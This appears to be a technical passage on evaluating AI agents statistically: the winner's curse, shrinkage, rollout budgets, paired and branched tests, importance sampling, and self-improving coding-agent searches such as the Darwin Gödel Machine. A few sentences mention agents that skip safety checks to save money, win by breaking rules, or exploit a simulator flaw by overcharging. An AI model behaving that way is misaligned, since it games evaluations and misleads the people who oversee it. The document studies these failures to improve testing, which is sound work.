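A few rollouts can also miss an event that determines a policy's expected return. For example, a policy that scores 10 in one run out of five and 0 otherwise has an expected return of 2, which is better than a policy that always scores 1. With three rollouts of each, the better policy has a 51% chance (0.8³) of scoring 0 every time and losing to the worse one. The more variable policy is therefore at a disadvantage here, but when it does win, its average score in the test is about 4.1, roughly twice its expected return.

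More rollouts generally help, but adding a few can make the better policy more likely to lose. It loses 13% of the time with nine rollouts and 32% with eleven, because a single payment of 10 no longer brings its average up to 1.

A policy that earns 1.5 in 98% of runs and loses 100 in the other 2% has an expected return of about −0.5, so it is worse than the policy that always returns 1. But 20 rollouts have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of including no loss, in which case the worse policy scores exactly 1.5 and is selected. The usual standard error is then zero, so it doesn't reveal the risk.

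The examiner would need 149 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. Showing that the policy is better than a sure 1 would take about 600 rollouts without a loss, because it is better only if it loses in fewer than about 0.5% of runs.

So small tests tend to favor policies with frequent small gains and rare disasters over policies with rare large gains, even if the latter earn more on average. An agent that saves money by skipping a safety check is an example of the favored kind. The examiner may learn more by creating conditions in which the check matters than by running more ordinary rollouts.

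Longer runs can make a rare disaster easier to detect. If a shopkeeper has one chance in 5,000 of making a ruinous mistake each day, about 2% of 100-day runs include one. Twenty runs of 100 days will probably not include one, but 20 runs of 1,000 days have a 98% chance of including at least one. The distribution of the total also becomes more symmetric over time when independent daily gains and losses are added, but more skewed when they compound.

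### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian shrinkage to correct the optimizer's curse. The examiner replaces each score with m + reliability × (score − m), calculating reliability from each candidate's own standard error, and picks the highest result. If the assumptions are right, this corrects the forecast and removes the advantage of noisy candidates.

The examiner has to estimate the true spread, for example by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the candidates' scores. In the noisy example, the expected result is 20 − 16 = 4, which is the correct τ². But a variance estimated from 20 scores is typically off by about a third, or 6.5 here. About 29% of the time, the estimate of τ² would be zero or negative, which would imply that all the candidates are equally good. The true spread is therefore hardest to estimate when the scores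 need the most shrinkage.

The choice of m can also be wrong. If one candidate is a new model from a strong developer and the rest are old, shrinking them all toward a common mean tends to underrate the new one. titotal also mentions that the candidates' errors may be correlated. Correlation reduces the winner's curse, so an examiner who assumes independent errors will correct too much.

In Hu and Tang's results, when winners were chosen using 16 questions, their leads over their rounds were on average 5.0 points too high, and shrinkage brought the average within 0.6 points of the truth. Shrinkage also removed most of the average error in the total gain over a series of rounds, but in individual settings the corrected gain ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

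One method for public leaderboards doesn't require skill to be normally distributed. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) applied it to 173 agents on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement, ranked the agents on each draw, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its own score on the full set. They scaled down the average excess, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268, and subtracted the result from the top score.

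The correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is small relative to the total score, but it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Xu and colleagues put 13 agents in the leading group because the data couldn't clearly separate them. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the correction lowered the winner's score by 3.1 and 3.9 points.

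To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked agents on half of a benchmark's tasks and measured the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it nearly removed the average bias, but the typical error for a single winner fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

The 0.9-point figure covers only the luck of which tasks the benchmark includes. It leaves out variation between runs, because Xu and colleagues took each agent's recorded answers as given. Other agents' totals on the same benchmark varied by about 1.5 points from run to run, so the leaders' scores are probably inflated by more than 0.9 points.

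### Testing the winner again

The simplest correction is to run the winner again after choosing it and report only the average of the new rollouts. Including the old rollouts in that average would bring back part of the bias.

The average of fresh rollouts is unbiased but may be noisy. In the example with a standard error of 4, repeating the test at the same size gives another standard error of 4, more than twice the winner's expected true lead. Shrinking the original score leaves a typical error of only 1.8 if the examiner has the right values of m and τ. Fresh rollouts don't require those values, but they need a larger sample to be equally precise. Hu and Tang also found noise when they scored the first and latest instructions on 64 new questions. The new scores removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as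 many of the gains.

The examiner also has to accept the new result. Suppose the winner does poorly and the examiner tests the runner-up, then the third candidate, and so on until one does well. The fresh rollouts are then part of the selection, and the chosen policy's score is again inflated by the winner's curse.

If no further rollouts are possible, the examiner can use half of the existing ones to choose a policy and the other half to report its score, but the choice will be worse. In the example, halving the data raises the standard error from 4 points to 5.7 and lowers the winner's expected true lead from 1.67 points to 1.24. Using the second half to decide whether to accept the winner doesn't necessarily help. When Hu and Tang tried this in their self-improvement loops with 16 questions, the final instructions were on average 1.6 points worse than when they kept the best scorer, a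 difference within the noise.

Keeping the data separate matters most when a developer uses the same questions for many rounds. Hu and Tang started GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, from the best program it had already found and had it choose among new versions using 16 questions. Its scores on the questions it used rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the gains on questions it had not used were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

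Correcting a policy's score doesn't improve the policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that methods that adjust only the estimate can't find a better policy if the chosen one is ineffective.

New data must also differ from the old in every way that luck could have affected the original score, so the winner should be tested on new tasks, not just rerun on the old ones. An agent that wins by breaking the rules will probably break them again in fresh runs.

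A flaw in the evaluation can persist even when completely separate data are used to choose a policy and to evaluate it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program for assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment method could raise employment above that of random assignment. A standard method, which predicts each person's chance of employment in each city and evaluates the new assignments with those predictions, estimated gains of around 60%. Bastani and colleagues also prove that training one model for choosing and another for evaluating doesn't solve the problem if both make the same kind of systematic error. Similarly, if the customers in a simulated shop respond too little to prices, an agent that overcharges will keep winning until the examiner tests it with real customers or in a simulator without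 that flaw.

### Intervals and lower bounds

An examiner may want to report a range for the winner's score instead of a single figure. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the usual 95% interval is no longer guaranteed to contain the true score 95% of the time when the examiner uses the same data to choose the candidate. With 20 equally good candidates, the winner's interval contains its true score only about 60% of the time.

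A simple fix is to use a margin wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. For one candidate chosen in advance, the examiner can be 95% confident that the true value is no more than 1.64 standard errors below the score. For the best of 20 independent scores, a margin of 2.80 standard errors gives the same confidence, whatever the true values are. In the example with a standard error of 1, this puts the lower bound on the winner's true value 1.4 points above the mean. With a standard error of 4, the bound is almost 3 points below the mean, so the examiner can't conclude that the winner is better than average.

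This margin is wider than necessary when one candidate is far ahead, because luck then played little part in the choice. Zrnic and Fithian (*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024) developed an interval that adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any dependence between the candidates. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, 2026) instead add some randomness to the choice of winners. They report shorter intervals than existing methods give, and winners almost as good as the top scorers.

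Some examiners also choose by the lower bound instead of the score, which penalizes candidates with noisy scores and can lead to a different choice from shrinkage. Suppose agent C averages $1,150 over 4 rollouts and agent D averages $1,050 over 64, with a standard deviation of $200 per rollout. Their lower bounds, using the margin for a single candidate, are about $986 and $1,009, so the lower-bound rule selects D. If the true expected returns of candidates of this kind have a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $100, shrinkage estimates an expected return of $1,075 for C and $1,047 for D, so it selects C.

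Shrinkage is the better rule for an owner who wants the highest expected profit and has a reasonable estimate of m and τ. The lower bound is better when a bad choice would be expensive to undo, but it favors candidates with a long record, and a promising new policy may never get enough rollouts to overtake them. It also gives no protection against rare disasters that did not occur in the runs. The policy that earned 1.5 in all 20 runs has an estimated standard error of zero, so its lower bound is also 1.5.

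## Spending a fixed budget of rollouts on many candidates

Giving more rollouts to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart can make the choice of winner depend less on luck. Suppose 16 shopkeepers compete over 100-day runs, with a budget of 640 rollouts. One rival's expected balance is 50 dollars below the best candidate's, four are 100 dollars below, and ten are 200 dollars below. Each candidate's balance has a standard deviation of 200 dollars across runs. With 40 rollouts each, the best candidate has the highest average about 85% of the time.

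Much of that budget is wasted on the ten weakest candidates, which together use 400 rollouts, although ten each would usually show that they are not the best. Most mistakes happen because the top two candidates are close, yet those two get only 80 rollouts between them.

### Close rivals need most of the rollouts

Researchers call this problem *best-arm identification*, after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each rival needs enough rollouts to separate it from the best candidate. By the rough formula n = 8V/Δ², that is 128 for the rival 50 dollars behind, 32 for each one 100 behind and 8 for each one 200 behind. The total budget therefore grows in proportion to

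V × (1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + …),

with one term for each rival's gap to the best candidate. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, use the sum of 1/Δ² as their measure of a problem's difficulty. A single rival 50 dollars behind adds as much to it as 16 rivals 200 dollars behind. Weak candidates are therefore cheap to include, while a near copy of the best one can cost more than all the others together. But choosing the near copy by mistake also costs little, so an examiner who only wants a good shopkeeper can stop early.

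The chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially as the budget grows relative to this sum. But the examiner doesn't know the gaps in advance, and *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that, without this knowledge, any method does about as badly on some problems as if its budget were smaller by a factor of log K, where K is the number of candidates. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proves that no single method achieves the best possible rate on every problem, even with two candidates and pass-or-fail scores.

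### Successive halving

*Successive halving*, from *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013), is simple and works well. The examiner divides the budget equally among a few rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. With 16 candidates and 640 rollouts, each of the four rounds uses 160 rollouts. All 16 candidates get 10 rollouts each, the best 8 get another 20 each, the best 4 another 40 and the last 2 another 80.

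In the example, this raises the chance of picking the best shopkeeper from 85% to about 97%. An equal split would need about 1,900 rollouts to do as well. The rollouts within each round can also run in parallel, which saves time when each one takes hours.

The 97% chance of success holds if the examiner ranks candidates by all their rollouts so far, which gives each finalist 150. The original method uses only the current round's results, which lowers the chance to about 93%. Pooling the rounds improves the choice, but the optimizer's curse still inflates the winner's pooled average.

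The first cuts are risky because the examiner can't reverse them. An earlier method, successive rejects, from *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* by Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, drops one candidate at a time. Khair and Komiyama changed only its schedule, moving rollouts from the early cuts to the late ones. In 10,000 simulations of each of 12 problems, the new schedule significantly lowered the error rate on nine problems and significantly raised it on one. On that problem, the first cut came after 27 rollouts per candidate instead of 53, and the error rate rose from 5.0% to 15.9%.

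### Candidates with unequal noise

Successive halving gives every surviving candidate the same number of rollouts, however erratic its results are. *Optimal computing budget allocation*, a method from research on simulation, also takes each candidate's variance into account. Rival i gets a number of rollouts proportional to

V(i)/Δ(i)²,

so a rival with twice the standard deviation gets four times as many. The leader takes part in every comparison, so its number is √V(leader) times the square root of the sum of n(i)²/V(i) over the rivals. With equal variances, the approximate numbers are:

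| Candidate | Equal split | Successive halving, if the ranking is right | Optimal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 40 | 150 | 193 |
| 50 dollars behind | 40 | 150 | 170 |
| 100 dollars behind (four) | 40 each | 30 or 70 each | 43 each |
| 200 dollars behind (ten) | 40 each | 10 or 30 each | 11 each |
| Chance of picking the best | 85% | 97% | 98% |

The optimal allocation does only slightly better here, and the 98% assumes the examiner already knows the gaps and variances. In practice, the examiner estimates them from a few rollouts of each candidate, allocates another batch and repeats. Early bad luck can then eliminate a candidate. If a candidate fails its first ten pass-or-fail runs, its estimated variance is zero and the formula gives it no more rollouts, but a candidate with a 20% success rate has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. Giving every candidate a minimum number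 of rollouts reduces this risk.

The advantage over halving is larger when the variances differ a lot. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) keeps the halving rounds but gives noisier candidates more rollouts within each round.

### When the early rounds use shorter tasks

Making the early runs shorter saves even more, but it can eliminate an agent that would be ahead by the end of the task. Suppose the examiner stops the first-round runs on day 25. Agent C buys a 300-dollar freezer on the first day and then earns 4 dollars a day more than its rivals. It is 200 dollars behind on day 25, level on day 75 and 100 dollars ahead on day 100. The average of ten 25-day runs has a standard error of only about 32 dollars, so C will almost certainly be eliminated in the first round. More short runs would make this mistake more certain, and shrinking the scores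 wouldn't help, because the error isn't random.

Real models can also differ only on longer tasks, as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did in the tests by Khanal and colleagues. Choosing between them after a first round on the short tasks would have been mostly luck.

The safest approach is to use full-length runs in every round and save rollouts only by running the weaker candidates fewer times. If that takes too much compute, the examiner can use existing full-length logs to check how early the ranking settles, or randomly pick a few candidates eliminated in the short round and run them to the end. If some of them do well, the short round is eliminating good candidates.

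### Giving both agents the same luck

The examiner can also reduce the noise in each comparison. In a paired test, both agents face the same tasks, starting states and random events, such as the same customers and the same late deliveries. If ρ is the correlation between their returns, the variance of the difference within a pair is

V_A + V_B − 2ρ√(V_A·V_B),

which equals 2V(1 − ρ) when the variances are equal. Pairing therefore multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of rollouts needed to detect a 100-dollar gap, from 63 per agent to about 32. A negative correlation would increase it.

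Pairing can greatly reduce the noise in a comparison when two policies behave alike. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes robot controllers that switch to a specially trained policy in situations that look risky. In a simulation of a two-armed robot, the original policy and the combined system were tested on the same 1,000 starting scenes. The original failed in 144 and the combined system in 133. If these were separate samples, the difference of 1.1 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.5 points. But the combined system succeeded in 19 scenes where the original had failed and failed in 8 where it had succeeded, and only these 27 scenes add noise to the paired comparison. The paired standard error is 0.5 points, so separate samples would need about nine times as many scenes for the same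 precision. The two sets of outcomes were so highly correlated partly because the combined system used the original policy in 876 of the scenes.

Two simulated shops that start from the same random seed can still get different customers. If the program draws all its random numbers from one sequence, a single extra order by agent A can shift every later draw. Fixing the draws for each day and each type of event in advance prevents this.

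Even then, long episodes weaken the pairing. After a few weeks, agent A may have a full drinks shelf and agent B an empty one, so the same heatwave helps only A. Suppose chance events affect both agents alike for the first 20 days and independently afterwards, with equal noise every day. The correlation between their results is then 0.2 over 100 days but 0.05 over 400 days. Language models diverge even sooner, since repeated runs of coding agents typically differ within the first 1% of their text. For such agents, most of the benefit of pairing probably comes from using the same tasks, which may be equally hard for both.

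### Restarting both agents from a saved state

Branching can restore some of the shared history. The examiner saves the complete state of a run partway through, including stock, cash and customers, and starts several continuations by each agent from that point. Both agents share the history before the save, so it adds no noise to the difference between their results.

How much this saves depends on how long the effects of luck last. Over a 20-day continuation, agent A's advantage of a dollar a day adds up to 20 dollars. If each day's noise is independent, a comparison needs about 314 continuations per agent, or about 6,300 simulated days, the same as 63 full runs. If every shock changes daily profit permanently, a 100-day run still has a standard deviation of 200 dollars, but a 20-day continuation has one of only about 18 dollars. About 14 continuations per agent, or 280 days, are then enough.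 Three ordinary runs, each saved at the start and on days 20, 40, 60 and 80, would supply the starting points.

Short continuations miss delayed effects, such as a freezer that takes 75 days to pay for itself. To include them, the examiner can have A run days 41 to 60 in one branch and B run them in the other, then have B finish both. If the saved states come from A's runs, the average differences for all five 20-day blocks add up to the full gap between A and B. However, running the later days brings back some of the noise.

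Branching works only where the evaluator can save and copy the environment's state, so it suits simulators and software projects but not real shops. A language-model agent also has to continue from another agent's notes and message history, which may put it at a disadvantage.

### Testing dangerous starting states more often

Ordinary rollouts provide very little information about rare failures. He et al. studied a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 0.036% of runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 2,800 ordinary rollouts on average to see one failure, and about 280,000 to see 100.

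The alternative is to test dangerous starting states more often than they normally occur, then correct for this by multiplying each result by the state's normal probability divided by its probability in the test. If every state that can lead to failure could be selected, the weighted failures averaged over all tests give an unbiased estimate of the normal failure rate.

Suppose 1% of starting states are dangerous and fail 3% of the time, while the rest fail 0.006% of the time, which gives the same overall failure rate of 0.00036. If half of the test runs start in dangerous states, one run in 67 fails, but the variance of the estimate falls only by a factor of about 3. Runs from dangerous states have a weight of 0.02 and runs from ordinary states have a weight of 1.98, so the rare failures in ordinary states cause most of the variance. If all the failures came from dangerous states, the variance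 would fall by a factor of 50. The method therefore depends on knowing where nearly all the failures start.

He and colleagues trained a small network to predict risk and used it to choose the test conditions. For the four-legged robot, they used it to select difficult terrain at every step instead of only at the start, so the weight of each run was the product of the weights from its steps. In about 120,000 such runs, the original policy failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 expected under ordinary sampling. After reweighting, the estimated failure rate was 0.000358 for the original policy and 0.000147 for the improved system.

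They used risky starting scenes to test a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. In 50 trials, the original policy's weighted failure rate was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The weights were so unequal that the effective sample size was only 12.4, meaning that 12.4 equally weighted trials would give the same precision for a typical average. This figure understates the precision here, because even 50 ordinary trials with the same failure rate would give a wider interval, about 17 points instead of 10.5. The failures probably occurred mostly in oversampled scenes, which have small weights. But the interval can't account for a type of failure that never occurred in the trials.

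### How automated searches divide their evaluations

Programs that search for better AI agents face the same budget problem, except that new candidates keep arriving. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps the working ones in an archive. The higher a version scores, and the fewer working versions it has directly produced, the more likely it is to produce the next one. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

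The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts another 50. It attempts a further 140 only if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing how noisy the scores were in early trials.

On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, an agent had to solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the full set of 50. The final agent solved 38% of those 50 tasks but 30.7% of the whole benchmark, while the starting agent solved about 14% of both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the larger test, as the optimizer's curse would predict, although the agent may also have adapted to the 50 tasks. The first stage was also strict, since an agent that solves 30.7% of tasks would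 pass it only about 16% of the time if the 10 tasks were typical.

The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded this lineage. Zhang and colleagues see these drops in score as useful steps toward the final agent, but some of them may be noise. If these agents varied as much as those in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a score on 60 fixed tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

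*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) assigns evaluations one task at a time. The program draws a random success rate for each agent from a distribution based on the agent's passes and failures so far, then gives the next task to the agent with the highest draw. This method, Thompson sampling, quickly stops testing an agent that fails nine tasks in a row. The program adds a new agent whenever the number of evaluations, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of agents. A budget of 800 evaluations therefore covers about 55 agents, compared with 13 if each agent were tested on 60 tasks.

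The program chooses which agent to modify next by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between this pooled score and the best result among an agent's descendants, even after they removed the most directly related results. The correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. They conclude that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how much it can be improved. Noise may explain part of the difference, because a pooled score averages more evaluations. When every agent counts equally, instead of in proportion to its number of evaluations, the correlations are 0.51 for the pooled score and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores.

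Running many evaluations in parallel introduced a bias. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so agents with few results looked too good and received more evaluations. Many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did much worse. Wang and colleagues could barely see the bias once an agent had more than 50 evaluations, but when dozens of agents share 800 evaluations, most never get that many.

Some of the successors compare agents more directly. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is more likely to reuse tasks that some agent has already failed. Agents then have more tasks in common, so the program can analyze why one succeeded where another failed. This also avoids using evaluations on tasks that every agent passes. But an agent given more of the hard tasks will have a lower raw success rate, so these rates are not directly comparable. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*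 (2026) replaces absolute scores with a ranking based on wins in pairwise comparisons.

It is harder to say which search method is best. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.3%). Wang and colleagues report only one result per method. Liu and colleagues report a three-task lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the same benchmark, but acknowledge that they ran few independent searches.

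In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) used two models and two benchmarks, repeated each search 12 times with equal numbers of evaluations, and tested the final agents on separate tasks. With a version of the Huxley-Gödel method, the final agents' scores had standard deviations of 2.4 to 4.7 points across repeated searches, so a lead of a few points in a single search could easily be luck.

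They also tested a simple search, which in each run scored 96 modified agents four times on the same 16 tasks and picked the best. On the separate tasks, these winners beat the starting agent by 1.6 to 3.2 points on average, compared with 3.7 to 6.6 for the Huxley-Gödel method. The Huxley-Gödel method used about 40% more evaluations on HumanEval+ and 50% more on Polyglot. Darzi and colleagues' own method predicts from the text of a change whether it will help, before testing it. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it scored 1.9 points higher than the Huxley-Gödel method, but the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7, so 12 searches per method were too few to show which was better.

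## Estimating a policy's return from another policy's episodes

Records of past episodes are especially useful when testing a new policy directly would be risky. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, online education and customer relations as tasks where people are part of the environment, so accurate simulators are hard to build and experiments can do harm. Normal operation already produces the data, and an analyst can reuse one log to evaluate any number of candidate policies.

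To estimate agent B's return from agent A's log, the analyst can use *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to episodes that B would have been more likely than A to produce. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, note that this works even when the log leaves out part of the situation the agent faced. But the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

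### From A's episodes to B's return

In a simplified shop, each episode lasts 50 days. Every morning agent A tosses a fair coin to decide whether to sell at a discount or at full price. Discount days always earn 30 dollars and full-price days 10, so A's expected return is 1,000 dollars. Agent B would choose the discount with 90% probability each day, so its expected return is 1,400 dollars. The analyst has A's log, knows how likely each agent is to choose each price, and wants to estimate B's return without running B.

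The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses, such as which customers come in. The responses depend on what the agent did, not on which agent did it. If the analyst divides the episode's probability under B by its probability under A, the responses cancel and only the actions remain. The result is the episode's importance weight,

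w = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(H),

where q(t) is B's probability of the action on day t divided by A's probability of the same action. A discount day has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a full-price day has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The ordinary importance sampling estimate from n episodes is

(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ)/n.

This estimate is unbiased because an episode's probability under A, multiplied by its weight, equals its probability under B. The expected value of wR under A therefore equals the expected value of R under B. For a single day, that value is 0.5 × 1.8 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 28 dollars, B's average daily earnings.

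One of the method's two requirements is that A must have some chance of taking every action B might take, because no weight can make up for an action that never appears in the log. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), which estimates agents' returns from operational logs, notes that collecting more episodes from the same behaviour policy doesn't solve this problem. Jiang and Xie mention that companies often add a little random exploration to simple one-step systems for this reason.

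The analyst also has to know A's action probabilities. Logs from language-model agents may mix different prompts, settings and versions of the agent, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The behaviour policy may then be unknown, in which case the analyst can't calculate the weights directly.

Two common variants use the same ratios. *Per-decision importance sampling* takes advantage of the fact that Tuesday's profit can't depend on Wednesday's decision. It multiplies each day's reward only by the ratios up to that day:

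w(1)r(1) + w(2)r(2) + … + w(H)r(H), where w(t) = q(1) × … × q(t).

This is also unbiased, because the later ratios average to 1 whatever happened before.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes:

(w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ).

The estimate then always stays within the range of returns in the log and usually has much lower variance, but it is biased. With only one episode in the log, the weight cancels and the estimate is A's return in that episode, whichever policy the analyst wanted to evaluate. The bias disappears as the log grows, though on long tasks this can take very many episodes.

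### Why the variance multiplies

A single day's ratio has an average of 1 and an average square of

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

A's coin tosses are independent, so the mean squared weight after H days is 1.64 to the power H, or about 141 after 10 days and 5.5 × 10¹⁰ after 50. The mean weight is always 1, so the variance of the weights is the mean squared weight minus 1. Because the ratios multiply, this variance grows exponentially, like the variance of a compounding balance.

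Most of the weights are close to zero. A typical 50-day episode has 25 discount days and 25 full-price days, so its weight is (1.8 × 0.2)²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹. The average stays at 1 only because of extremely rare episodes in which A behaves like B. An episode with 45 discount days has a weight of about 98 million, but only about one in 475 million of A's episodes has 45 or more.

The mean squared weight grows much more slowly if the policies are nearly alike. If B chose the discount 55% of the time, the mean squared ratio would be 1.01 per day, and the mean squared weight after 50 days would be only 1.6. In this shop, keeping the same precision on a task four times as long requires halving the difference between the policies' daily probabilities. Days on which both policies would choose each price with the same probability don't change the weight, because their ratio is 1.

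Language models take many more steps than a shopkeeper if every token counts as an action. Even if two versions of a model are so similar that the mean squared ratio is 1.001 per token, the mean squared weight after 10,000 tokens is about 22,000. This also affects training. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the product of per-token ratios can have high variance that changes with length.

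### What an analyst would see

Suppose the log has 1,000 episodes of 50 days each. The ordinary estimate of B's return averages exactly 1,400 dollars, the correct value, over all possible logs. But an analyst has only one log, and the estimate is too low in about 99% of logs. It is below 140 dollars in about 96% of logs and below one dollar in about 60%. In about 1.2% of logs, A happened to choose the discount on at least 40 days of some episode, and the estimate is too high. In about 0.3%, it is nearly 20,000 dollars or more.

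The usual standard error is far too small here because a typical log is missing the episodes that cause nearly all the variance. In such a log, the episode most like B has 36 discount days and a weight of 0.25. The estimate is about 40 cents and its calculated standard error is about 31 cents, but the true standard error is about 11 million dollars.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this check is unreliable in general. For any tolerance, they give a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, however different the two distributions are. In their simulation, which used up to a million samples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small while the estimate was still wrong.

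Per-decision weighting lowers the variance here by a factor of about 250, as much as shortening the task by 11 days would, but the variance still grows at the same rate with task length. The early profits now have moderate weights, but the weight on day 50's profit is still the full product of 50 ratios.

Weighted importance sampling does better on this task. Its estimate from 1,000 episodes is usually between 1,190 and 1,260 dollars, because it depends almost entirely on the few episodes with the most discount days. This range lies between A's return and B's, so an analyst would correctly rank B above A but wrongly rank it below a third agent known to earn 1,300 dollars. Even a million episodes would typically raise the estimate only to about 1,300 dollars.

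### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* expresses this loss of precision as a number of episodes. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it as the number of episodes from the target policy itself that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. That number depends on variances that the analyst usually can't calculate, so most people use an approximation:

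effective sample size ≈ n/(mean squared weight).

To calculate it from a log, they divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the shop, 1,000 episodes of different lengths give:

| Days (H) | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 episodes | Episodes needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 372 | 2 |
| 10 | 141 | 7 | 40 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.05 | 1,600 |
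| 50 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00000002 | 98 million |

The last column comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis, who proved that the required number of episodes is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over episodes from the target policy. The variance gives too high a number because it includes episodes so rare that a good estimate doesn't need them. In the shop, D is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 per day, so the required number grows by a factor of 1.45 a day instead of 1.64, which is slower but still exponential.

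These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. At 50 days, the logarithm of the weight varies enough to change the required sample size by a factor of about 100 in either direction. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the theorems also bound the error for sample sizes above and below the threshold. At the threshold, the estimate starts to be usable but is not yet precise enough to separate two similar agents.

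Elvira and colleagues warn against relying on the approximate effective sample size calculated from a log. It is never below 1, however bad the estimate is. For the typical log of 1,000 50-day episodes, it is about 1.6, which is low but doesn't show how much the log is missing. The formula also ignores the returns. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of episodes, even if the expected return depends on a rare disaster that the log doesn't contain.

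Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest looking at the largest weight as a share of the total, and treating the sample as large enough when the expected share is below a threshold such as 1%. In the typical shop log, the largest weight's share is 78%. This check can fail too. Suppose the target policy produces one particular episode about half the time, while the behaviour policy produces it once in a million episodes. A log of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly not include it, and all the weights will be equal, at about 0.5. No single weight stands out, but the average weight should be 1, so the analyst should check the average as well. In the typical shop log it is about 0.0003, a clear sign that the estimate is useless.

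### Errors that double with every step

The shop's error grows quickly because its two policies differ every day. Guo and colleagues built a harder task to show how bad the growth can be. At each of H steps, the agent chooses between two actions, and it earns one point at the end only if it chose the first action every time. The behaviour policy chooses at random and the target policy always chooses the first action, so the target policy's true return is 1.

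A logged episode matches the target policy with probability 1/2ᴴ. Its weight is then 2ᴴ, and every other episode has a weight of zero. The variance of the estimate from n episodes is

(2ᴴ − 1)/n,

so each extra step doubles the number of episodes needed for the same precision. Per-decision weighting has no effect, because the only reward comes at the last step, after all the ratios.

Guo and colleagues also prove that weighted importance sampling can need a number of episodes that grows as 2ᴴ. On this task, the weighted estimate is 0 until the log includes a completely correct episode, and exactly 1 from then on. When every weight is zero, the formula is undefined, so Guo and colleagues set the estimate to 0, the value it approaches for a target policy that almost always chooses the first action. For an even chance of including a correct episode, the log needs about 710 episodes at 10 steps,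 727,000 at 20 steps and 8 × 10¹⁴ at 50 steps. The weighted estimate has low variance on long tasks only because it is nearly always 0, when the true value is 1.

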